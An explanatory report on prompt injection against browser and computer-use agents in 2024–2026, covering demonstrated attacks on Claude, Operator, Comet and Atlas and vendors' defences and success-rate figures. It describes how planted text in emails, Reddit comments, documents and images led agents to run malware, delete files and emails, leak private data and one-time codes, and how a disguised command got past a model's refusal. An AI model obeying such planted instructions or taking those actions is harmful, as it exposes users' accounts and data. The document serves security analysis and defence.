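# Prompt injection against browser and computer-use agents, 2024–2025

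## How a web page can give orders to an AI agent

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes a command line. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened computer use to software developers in October 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the search company Perplexity released agents for ordinary users during 2025. These products appeal to people because they work on websites and programs built for humans, so nobody has to write a separate connection for each one. But much of what an agent reads during a task, such as product reviews, forum comments, incoming email and shared documents, comes from people its user has never met.

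In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into content that an AI model reads, and the model follows the attacker instead of the user. The term dates from 2022, when people mostly worried about applications that pasted outside text into a developer's prompt. Agents face the indirect form, in which the attacker has no access to the AI system and leaves instructions where an agent is likely to find them.

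### The agent's loop

After a user makes a request, such as booking a table for Friday, an agent works in a loop. The software around the model takes a screenshot or extracts the page's text, and adds it to the model's context, which is all the text and images from which the model generates its next output. The model then chooses an action, such as clicking a point, typing words or scrolling down. The software performs the action and adds a screenshot of the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or hands control back to the user. OpenAI, in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), calls the parts of the loop perception, reasoning and action, and notes that the model considers past screenshots as well as the current one. A sentence the agent read ten pages ago can therefore still affect what it does now.

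Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, describes how outside text reaches Claude. Claude issues a structured request, such as a left click at certain coordinates, and the developer's program carries it out and sends back the result. That result arrives in a message with the role "user", the same role as the message holding the person's original request. A tag marks the contents as tool output, which gives the model a clue about where the text came from. Even so, Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes "follows commands found in content even when they conflict with your instructions", and gives web pages and images as examples of such content. Anthropic had already warned in *Developing a computer use model*, at the 2024 launch, that a model interpreting screenshots from an internet-connected computer may come across an attacker's text in them.

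Claude can now request several actions at once, which the developer's program runs in order. One batch can complete a multi-step operation in a single turn, so Anthropic tells developers who want a human to approve important steps to put the check before each individual action.

### An email written for the agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the unread messages in an inbox and summarise them. OpenAI, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), uses this as its hypothetical case, and the attack on it has four stages: planting, trigger, misreading and action. (Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave, a rival browser maker, divide the chain in nearly the same way in *Agentic Browser Security*, their account of a flaw in Perplexity's Comet.)

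The attacker plants the text by sending an email. It might look like a supplier's enquiry to a human reader, but some of its sentences address the AI agent. In Anthropic's version of the example, those sentences are white on a white background, so the user never sees them. This can work against agents that read a page's underlying text, but an attack on an agent that uses only screenshots would need something that shows up in the image.

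The attack starts only when the user, unaware of it, asks for the summary. To produce it, the agent opens the message, which puts the attacker's sentences in the model's context alongside the user's request. The model should treat the email only as material to summarise, but it may mistake part of it for a further instruction, perhaps to find the user's tax documents and forward them to an outside address. If it does, the agent can carry out that instruction from the user's own account, using the mail program's ordinary buttons.

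A similar attack succeeded in Anthropic's own tests before it released its browser extension. An email posing as a notice from the employer said that messages had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic reported in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that its later defences stopped that particular attack. This kind of attack also fails if the agent finishes its task without opening the planted message.

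### Why this is a weakness of design

Software has faced similar attacks for decades, and the best known, SQL injection, has a good fix. Applications query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, for instance, a search box, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

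David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is dangerous to expect prompt injection to follow the same history as SQL injection. The centre published the piece in December 2025. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line both reach the model as tokens, and no mechanism inside it guarantees that it will follow one and not the other. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user, mark outside text as data, or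 scan for suspicious passages, but these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using those privileges for them. The classical kind can be fixed, but for language models he thinks it is sensible to assume that some confusion will remain and to limit the harm it can do.

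His wording varies in strength. In places he writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and in one place he says flatly that the risk cannot be mitigated. The cautious version seems better supported. The missing boundary shows that present methods come with no guarantee, but it does not rule out a future model with a real boundary or show how often attacks succeed against existing models.

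*Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "The cautious version" should read "The cautious version seems the better supported one: the missing boundary shows that present methods come with no guarantee."*

People have no built-in boundary between instructions and data either, yet most employees do not obey every email they open. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) draws on this comparison, calling the attack a form of social engineering, like phishing. OpenAI has since said that the problem, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. On this view, training can still make an agent wary enough to be useful. But an attacker can keep rewording a failed attempt, so better training only makes attacks less likely to succeed, whereas a parameterised query prevents SQL injection. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can access.

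David C therefore puts most weight on ordinary, non-AI restrictions on what the system can do. He cites a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent summarising a stranger's email would then be unable to send or delete mail. This would defeat the attack in the example, but it would also make the agent much less useful.

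### Logged-in sessions and the same-origin policy

A browser may have a recipe page open in one tab and a bank account in the next. The same-origin policy limits the risk by stopping code from one website from reading another website's data. The bank recognises its customer by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores at login and sends back with each later request. While the session lasts, the bank treats the browser's requests as the user's.

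The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, found that agentic browsers (browsers with an agent built in) automatically reuse the user's cookies for requests the agent makes, so the agent can use the accounts the user is logged in to. It can read a page in one account, keep the contents in its context, and type them into a different site. The same-origin policy does not prevent this because it governs code inside web pages, while the agent acts from the user's position, and the policy has never stopped users from copying a line from a bank statement into a public forum. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" here, which is right about this attack, though the policy still restricts scripts.

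Trail of Bits proposes extending the policy to the agent. Once the context holds material from one site, the agent could send requests only to that site. If the context holds material from several sites, the agent could send no requests at all, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model's output. The rule is simple, but it would prevent an agent that had read one shop's prices from opening a second shop to compare them.

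### Three places to put an agent

The products of 2024 and 2025 differ a good deal in what a successful injection could reach.

| Product | First release | Where the agent works | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | A desktop the developer supplies | Programs, files, command line |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | A browser on OpenAI's servers | Accounts the user signs in to there |
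| Comet | 9 July 2025 | The user's own browser | Existing logged-in sessions |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 August 2025 | The user's own browser | Existing logged-in sessions |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | The user's own browser | Existing logged-in sessions |

Claude computer use, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), gives the model broad control of a computer but, by default, little access to personal data. Anthropic's reference version runs in a container, an environment isolated from the host machine, and is not signed in to any account unless someone supplies a login. The main concern is the command line, since Willison had Claude install missing software packages and compile and run a program, and an attacker who controlled the agent could try the same.

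Operator used its own remote browser, which did not have the user's cookies. OpenAI, in *Introducing Operator* (2025), described a takeover mode in which the user typed passwords and payment details while the agent took no screenshots. This kept the password out of the context, but the account was still exposed afterwards because the remote browser stayed logged in. The exposure grew only as the user chose to log in to each site. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025.

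An agent that runs in the user's own browser can start a task with the user already logged in to sites. Perplexity's Comet adds an assistant in a sidebar to Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025). Perplexity released it to a limited group in July and widely in October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). Anthropic began its Chrome extension as a pilot with 1,000 users, who could grant or revoke access site by site. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, such as financial services. Two days before Anthropic announced the pilot, Willison wrote that he expected the whole concept to prove "fatally flawed", and he repeated the remark in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). The extension is now available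 on every paid Claude plan, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* confirms that it uses the user's existing logins.

An agent can act in a user's accounts even when its access to the machine is restricted, as ChatGPT Atlas shows. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or open other applications at launch. It could still act in the user's accounts unless the user chose a logged-out mode. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 but kept the agent features, both locally and remotely. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that the desktop app has a built-in browser that can log into accounts and download files,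 and that a separate cloud browser runs on OpenAI's servers.

### What an attack success rate counts

Tests of these agents usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The two rates can be very different. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds ten times in all. The rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario is also 10% if all the successes fall in one scenario, but 100% if one falls in each.

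Anthropic has published both per-attempt and per-scenario success rates. VentureBeat reports that professional testers made ten attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in each of 129 web environments; the per-scenario rate is the share of environments where at least one attempt worked. For the earlier Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and that the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.822²⁰⁰ is very nearly 1). The lower observed figure suggests that attacks succeed easily in some situations and almost never in others.

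The reported success rate also depends on which attacks are counted. In its November 2025 browser tests, Anthropic allowed an attacker 100 attempts per environment and counted only the attacks that the model encountered. Counting every planted attack, including those on pages the agent never opened, would give a lower rate for the same behaviour.

The per-scenario rate better describes the risk from an attacker who can keep trying against one target. The per-attempt rate is a better fit for text left once on a busy page, but every visiting agent is a new attempt, so a rate of 1% can still mean many victims.

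## What outside researchers made released products do

Much of the public evidence about these attacks comes from single demonstrations, in which a researcher plants text, gives the agent an ordinary request and records what happens. The first demonstrations appeared within days of the first product's release.

### Claude computer use, October 2024

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a web page could get Claude to install malware. He describes the test in *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He set up a server of the kind intruders use to control other people's machines, made a program that would connect to it, and linked to the program from a web page. He then had Claude open the page.

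Rehberger's first versions of the page tried to make Claude fetch the program through the command line. Claude refused, citing the untrusted address and the potentially dangerous commands. Rehberger then tried an approach closer to what works on people and asked in plain words. Claude clicked the link and downloaded the file. When it could not find the file in the downloads folder, it searched the machine, made the file executable, and ran it, which gave Rehberger remote control of the computer. The page did not include instructions for finding the file or making it run. Claude worked out those steps itself, with the same persistence that makes it useful on legitimate tasks.

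The only safeguard Rehberger describes encountering was the model's own cautious behavior. Anthropic had released the feature as a beta, and he credits the company with being open about the danger.

The security firm HiddenLayer got Claude to delete every file on the machine it was operating. In *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, Martin (2024) posed as a user and asked Claude to open a PDF of set-up instructions and follow them. The PDF contained a command to erase the system. Claude recognised the command as dangerous and stopped. When Martin disguised the command and added a false assurance that running it was acceptable, Claude ran it.

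Martin's test was a hard case for Claude because the user had asked it to follow the document's instructions, so it had to judge which ones the user would have wanted. Martin ran the test in Anthropic's isolated container, so the command destroyed only a disposable system. On a working computer, the same command could delete the user's files. HiddenLayer sells software that detects such attacks, and Martin's article ends by recommending it.

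### Operator, February 2025

OpenAI's Operator had more protection. It could tell the user to watch what it was doing, and it could pause to ask the user to confirm an action. Rehberger paid $200 for a month's access to test these protections.

In the main test in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, Rehberger planted instructions in an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. An issue is a bug report or request, and on most public projects a stranger can open one. He gave Operator the issue's address or asked it to investigate the issue, as a developer might. Operator followed a link in the issue to an outside page that he controlled. It also opened the settings page of the user's logged-in account on Hacker News, a discussion site, copied the private email address there, and entered it on the outside page. A similar attack using the travel site Booking.com exposed a home address and a phone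 number. Operator's confirmation requests did not cover every way that data can leave a browser.

Getting Operator to change something was harder than getting it to leak data. When the planted text contained an instruction to submit an altered form, Operator generally stopped and asked the user first. Early on, it once updated the status line of Rehberger's GitHub account without asking, but he could not reproduce this. The leaks were not fully reliable either, and depended partly on how he worded the user's request. He describes both the attacks and the defences as probabilistic.

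Some of the researcher's attempts set off OpenAI's detector. He waited a few days to see whether it would learn to recognise the attack, but his retries often worked straight away. He was also improving the planted text as he went, which makes this weaker evidence against the detector.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the details, with videos, about three weeks before he published. The demonstrations kept working for roughly two more weeks and then stopped. He did not know what OpenAI had changed, and thought other ways past the defences very likely remained. He advised readers to keep Operator away from sensitive accounts such as their main email.

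### Comet, April to October 2025

Perplexity learned about this kind of attack on Comet before it released the browser, through an audit of the assistant that it had hired Trail of Bits to do. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes five attacks from that audit, which was under way in April 2025. In each attack, a user asked for a summary of a page that the testers controlled, and the assistant opened the user's Gmail and sent email contents to the testers' server. Some pages imitated security checks, and others imitated messages from the system or the user. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

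Brave reported a new attack to Perplexity on 25 July, about two weeks after Comet's release. This attack also began with a request for a summary.

Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated the attack on Reddit. They put their instructions in a comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user only had to open the post and press Comet's button for summarising the page. The assistant then opened the user's Perplexity account page, read the email address there, and began a login with it, which caused Perplexity to email the user a one-time code. Because the user was already logged in to Gmail, the assistant could open the message and read the code. It then posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. With both, the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account.

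Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request, and it did not ask the user to approve the login or the public reply. The attacker needed only the ability to comment on a popular website.

Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report on 27 July and released a first fix. Brave tested again the next day and found the fix incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published the details on 20 August. After publishing, Brave tested further, found that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported it again.

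The marketing news site PPC Land quoted Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the vulnerability was fixed and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it. The two companies may have meant different things by "fixed", since a fix can stop the demonstrated attack while similar attacks still work. On 22 October, Perplexity's security team described malicious prompt injection as unsolved.

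On 21 October, Brave published a second way to inject instructions into Comet, whose users could take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image, in a colour that a person would hardly notice against the background, and the assistant acted on them. A filter that checks only a page's text would miss these instructions. Brave had reported the problem on 1 October, and its timeline lists no fix before publication.

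Other agentic browsers had similar flaws. Fellou followed instructions in a page's visible text when the user had only asked it to go to the page. Chaikin and Sahib used invisible page text to make Opera Neon, then in early access, extract the email address from a user's Opera account (*Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*). Opera fixed the flaw before they published.

Brave had a commercial interest in all this. It found the first Comet flaw while comparing other products with an agent it was building for its own assistant, Leo. Its four recommendations apply to Leo as much as to Comet:

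- The browser should keep the user's request separate from the page's content when it passes both to the model, and should always treat the content as untrusted.
- An independent check should compare each action the model proposes with what the user asked for.
- The user should have to approve sensitive actions, such as sending an email, immediately before they happen.
- Agentic browsing should be a separate mode with minimal permissions, which nobody can enter by accident.

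Chaikin and Sahib do not expect the first measure to be enough. They write that once a model has read untrusted content, the browser must treat the model's output as potentially unsafe. The fourth measure looks the strongest against the Reddit attack, because an assistant that can only read the current page cannot fetch a code from Gmail, even if it follows the planted text. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas.

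### Atlas, October 2025

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October, and a pseudonymous security researcher published a demonstration the same day. In it, the user asked for a summary of a document in Google Docs. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that the document also contained an instruction in barely legible grey text, and that ChatGPT produced the phrase it dictated instead of a summary. The technology news site The Register reproduced the result.

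Another early user targeted the clipboard. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a page whose buttons replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link when the agent clicked them. The user could later paste the link without looking and end up on a fake login page. This is not quite prompt injection, since the agent only has to click a button and need not obey any planted instruction.

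On 24 October the security firm NeuralTrust added a third case. Atlas had a single bar for web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) showed that Atlas could treat a disguised instruction in that bar as the user's own request. The user had to put the text there first, and in the demonstration the agent only opened NeuralTrust's website. Jordà suggests that the same trick could delete files from a user's Google Drive, but did not demonstrate this. NeuralTrust published the flaw on the day it found it, which gave OpenAI no time to fix it beforehand.

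In the attacks on Comet, private data reached an attacker, which did not happen in any of these Atlas cases. This may be because Atlas had better safeguards or because the researchers had only had a few days to test it. Rehberger, whom Tangermann quotes, thought that OpenAI's controls made attacks harder but that carefully written web content could still make Atlas produce an attacker's text or use its tools.

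When Nolan asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to a long post on X in which Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, addressed the general concern. Stuckey wrote that OpenAI eventually wanted people to trust the agent as they would a competent and security-aware colleague. He said the company had attacked its own system in tests, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and built systems to detect and block attacks, including a rapid response to new attack campaigns. But he wrote that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend significant time and resources on it.

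Stuckey also advised users to choose logged-out mode whenever a task did not need their accounts, and to keep logged-in mode for narrowly defined tasks on very trusted sites. On sensitive sites, a feature called Watch Mode would pause the agent if the user moved away from the tab.

Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, approved of the logged-out mode and the rapid response, which he thought would shorten the useful life of any new attack. He was less happy that logged-in mode left security decisions to users. In one informal test, he tried Watch Mode, a safeguard OpenAI had only just described, on GitHub and an online bank. It did not seem to start on either site, and Atlas kept working after he switched to another application.

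Another weakness of the advice about trusted sites is that GitHub, Reddit and Google Docs are reputable but display text from strangers.

### Six tools in one test, published June 2026

LayerX, a company that sells browser security, later tried one attack on six agents. The user asked each agent to complete a task on a web page that LayerX had prepared. All six copied login credentials from the user's GitHub repository and sent them to the testers. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that none treated this as a breach of its rules. The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had set up for the test.

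| Tool | LayerX reported it on | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

Five of the six failures were about eight months old when LayerX published them. The outcomes are as LayerX reported them. Mascellino had contacted the vendors but had no replies to print.

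### How much a demonstration can prove

One successful attack is enough to prove that a released product can fail in a particular way. HiddenLayer, NeuralTrust and LayerX sell security products, and Brave makes a rival browser. Those interests may well affect which findings get published and how alarming they sound, but they don't change the fact that a leak happened when somebody has recorded it or, as with the Google Docs test, repeated it.

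Outside research makes it much harder to learn how often these attacks succeed, because researchers mostly publish the attempts that worked and rarely count the rest. Opera's staff reproduced Brave's attack on Neon, and Opera reports that it worked 10% of the time but does not give the number of attempts. Opera rated the risk as low, partly because of that rate and partly because an attacker first had to lure the user to a malicious page.

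Small changes in wording can also determine whether an attack works. One attack in the Trail of Bits audit worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled some words. When they corrected the spelling, Comet's assistant identified the message as fraudulent and ignored it. A researcher who had started with the correct spelling might have concluded that Comet was safe from that attack.

Demonstrations also go out of date, so an old success does not show that the current version is still vulnerable. Rehberger's attack on Operator had stopped working before he published it, and OpenAI has since withdrawn both Operator and Atlas as separate products. A flaw may also remain even if an attack fails when retested. Brave's test of 13 August 2025 suggested that Perplexity had patched Comet, but Brave's later tests found that the problem remained.

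## The vendors' defences, their own measurements and the risk they say remains

Vendors can run thousands of attacks against their own agents, with safeguards on and off, and count the failures, which outside researchers can rarely do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such counts. They need careful reading because the vendor chooses both the attacks and the defences.

### How the layers work

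Both companies use several layers of defence, starting with the model's training. Anthropic puts planted instructions into simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds official or urgent. OpenAI has developed what it calls an instruction hierarchy, which aims to teach models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Training protects the agent on every page it reads, but for the reasons David C gives, it can only make the agent less likely to follow planted instructions.

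An injection classifier is a separate detector that scans what the agent reads. Anthropic's current detectors, which it calls probes, examine the result of each tool call, such as the text of a page Claude has just opened. When a probe detects a likely attack, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, check with the user. Because this warning goes to the model the attacker is trying to mislead, detecting an attack does not by itself stop it. OpenAI's monitor for Operator instead paused the agent.

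An action check examines what the agent is about to do. In Claude's Chrome extension, a classifier compares actions such as opening a new site or typing into a page with the user's original request, and blocks any that don't match. Brave had recommended this kind of check. If the user wanted an inbox summary and the agent is about to forward a tax document, the check can stop it even though the probe missed the email. A mismatch is harder to detect when the attacker wants something close to what the user wants. One of OpenAI's examples is an apartment listing with hidden text that gets the agent to recommend that apartment. No action looks out of place, because the user asked for a recommendation.

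Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the action check independently, because the probes examine incoming data and the check examines outgoing actions. But that doesn't guarantee they fail independently. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the automated action check can see the latest screenshot. That screenshot may contain the attacker's text, so one passage might mislead both the probes and the check.

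OpenAI designs its agents to ask the user before they complete a purchase or send an email, and Watch Mode requires the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites. Both measures depend on the user paying attention, and someone who has approved many harmless clicks may well approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic has moved away from asking about every step, and its extension's newer side panel approves actions automatically unless the classifier flags them.

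Limits on sites and logins work even when no person or system recognises the attack. Logged-out mode is the clearest example. OpenAI also asks users to approve certain links before ChatGPT opens them. Anthropic blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and a company's administrator can restrict Claude to an approved list. Anthropic blocked financial services altogether during the pilot, but Claude now asks permission before it opens a financial site. Users can also let the password manager 1Password fill in a login, so that the password and any one-time code never enter Claude's context. As with Operator's takeover mode, this protects the password, but the agent can still use the account after login.

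### Operator's figures, January 2025

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards published at its release, gives results for 31 prompt injection scenarios. The agent was susceptible in 62% of them with no mitigations, in 47% with protective prompting alone, and in 23% in its final form. OpenAI had collected these scenarios because older versions of the model had failed them at some point, so the 23% mostly shows how far it had fixed known failures, and the 62% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary attack would have worked. OpenAI reviewed the examples by hand and found only one that remained truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

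OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, in which testers play the attacker. It caught all but one (99%), a borderline case that Operator did not fall for. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. Even this low rate matters because an agent sees many screens. If a task takes 100 screens and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pause is 1 − (1 − 0.0034)¹⁰⁰, about 29%. In practice the errors probably cluster on certain kinds of page, so fewer tasks would be interrupted, some of them repeatedly.

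False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained a planted instruction, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users would soon learn to click through the alarms.

After testers made new discoveries in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a single day. The speed is a strong argument for a separate detector, since retraining the agent would be a much bigger job. But the earlier 79% rate means that about one attack in five had been getting past the monitor.

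OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks and found that it asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. The tasks were ordinary but risky, such as sending email, and the test measured mistakes the model made without an attacker involved. Under attack the figure could be lower, because the model itself decides when to ask, and text that misleads it about the task may also mislead it about the need for approval. Rehberger's demonstration a few weeks later, in which Operator typed private data into an outside page, showed a related gap. OpenAI called confirmations, Watch Mode and refusals "speed bumps for potential attackers", which seems accurate.

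### OpenAI's automated attacker

By December 2025 OpenAI was using a language model to look for attacks on ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attacker succeeded when it got the browser agent to carry out a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction. Such a task can take dozens of steps, and it may only become clear at the end whether the attack worked. OpenAI considers reinforcement learning well suited to such delayed and infrequent rewards.

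The attacker tests each draft of an injection in a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over them. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

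In OpenAI's example, the attacker puts an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent comes across the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

When a new kind of attack succeeds, OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. It also uses the records of those attacks to improve its monitors and the safety instructions in the model's context. It can also add to this process techniques that it sees real attackers use. When OpenAI described the method, it had already given all Atlas users a new model produced by one round of this training.

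OpenAI published no success rate for the attacker, before or after the retraining. The resignation example shows that a serious attack on Atlas was possible, but not how much harder such attacks became. An automated attacker also may not find most of the attacks that people would. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks. OpenAI's attacker may have narrowed that gap, since it found attacks that the company's human testers had not, but OpenAI did not report what the testers found that the attacker had missed.

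### What OpenAI acknowledged

In this account of the attacker, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to the scams that people face online. It expected adversaries to keep adapting. It also wrote that the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", meaning guarantees that hold every time. That is a weaker claim than calling them impossible, and OpenAI offered no proof that they are. Its reasoning is close to David C's.

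OpenAI was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly could "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time", and said it aimed to make attacks more difficult and expensive. It did not conclude that people should stop using browser agents. The comparison with scams supports continued use up to a point, since people still use email and online banking even though fraud persists.

The comparison with scams is weaker on scale. A scammer has to fool each person separately, whereas many users run the same model. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. That is too strong by Anthropic's own figures, because an attack that works once often fails when repeated. Still, an attacker who found a reliable wording could use it against all of the model's users at once.

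OpenAI repeated Stuckey's advice about logged-out mode, and suggested that users who need their accounts sign in only to the sites the task requires. It also told users to read confirmation requests carefully and to give specific instructions instead of asking the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. OpenAI said that specific instructions do not remove the risk, and its own example supports this, because the user's request for an out-of-office reply was very narrow.

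### Anthropic's rates and the attackers behind them

Anthropic has published many more figures than its competitors. In June 2026 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contained a single prompt injection score, 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, and that Google's and Meta's cards contained none. OpenAI's score covers known attacks on one kind of connection, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's browser results.

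The table gives Anthropic's main browser results as percentages of attack attempts. In November 2025, and for Opus 4.5 in 2026, Anthropic counted only the attacks that reached the model.

| Published | Attacks | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases in 29 scenarios | Claude for Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
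| Summer 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| July 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Same as for Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Attacks made against Opus 4.7, 110 environments | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| September 2026 | Same as for Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

When Anthropic announced the first of these results, Willison objected that 11.2% was still a catastrophic failure rate. That seems right for an agent that can read and send a person's email and that any stranger can attack with a message.

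The November test used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. Against Opus 4.5, the safeguards from the extension's launch reduced the attacker's success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, although Anthropic's mitigations had halved the rate in the August test. The improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. Gray Swan, a security firm, measured much higher rates against the same model when it allowed repeated attempts at strong attacks, reaching 63% by the hundredth attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

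By the summer of 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even with the probes and classifiers off. Anthropic retired the test and switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. These attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards of November 2025 and 17.6% of the time without them. The safeguards therefore prevented about a twentieth of the successful attacks, compared with more than four-fifths in the original test.

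Several other things changed between those two tests. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 without extended thinking in November and with it in 2026, when the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. Anthropic also replaced the grader, the system that decides whether an attack succeeded, because the old one was no longer available. The new grading produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the rate. The stronger attacks are the most likely explanation for the increase.

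A test on coding agents nearly isolates the attacker's effect on the success rate. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With probes on, the older version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.39% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, the new version succeeded in 18.21% of attempts. It succeeded at least once in every scenario, compared with 11 scenarios for the older version. With the probes off, the success rate was 2.68% for the older version and 90.93% for the new one.

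Anthropic regards the new Shade as a stress test, since Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it was tested on, which a real attacker could not do. The runs also tested coding rather than browsing, and used probes without the action check. So the 18% is not a prediction for Claude in Chrome. The test does show that a better attacker can raise a reported rate more than fortyfold against the same model and safeguards.

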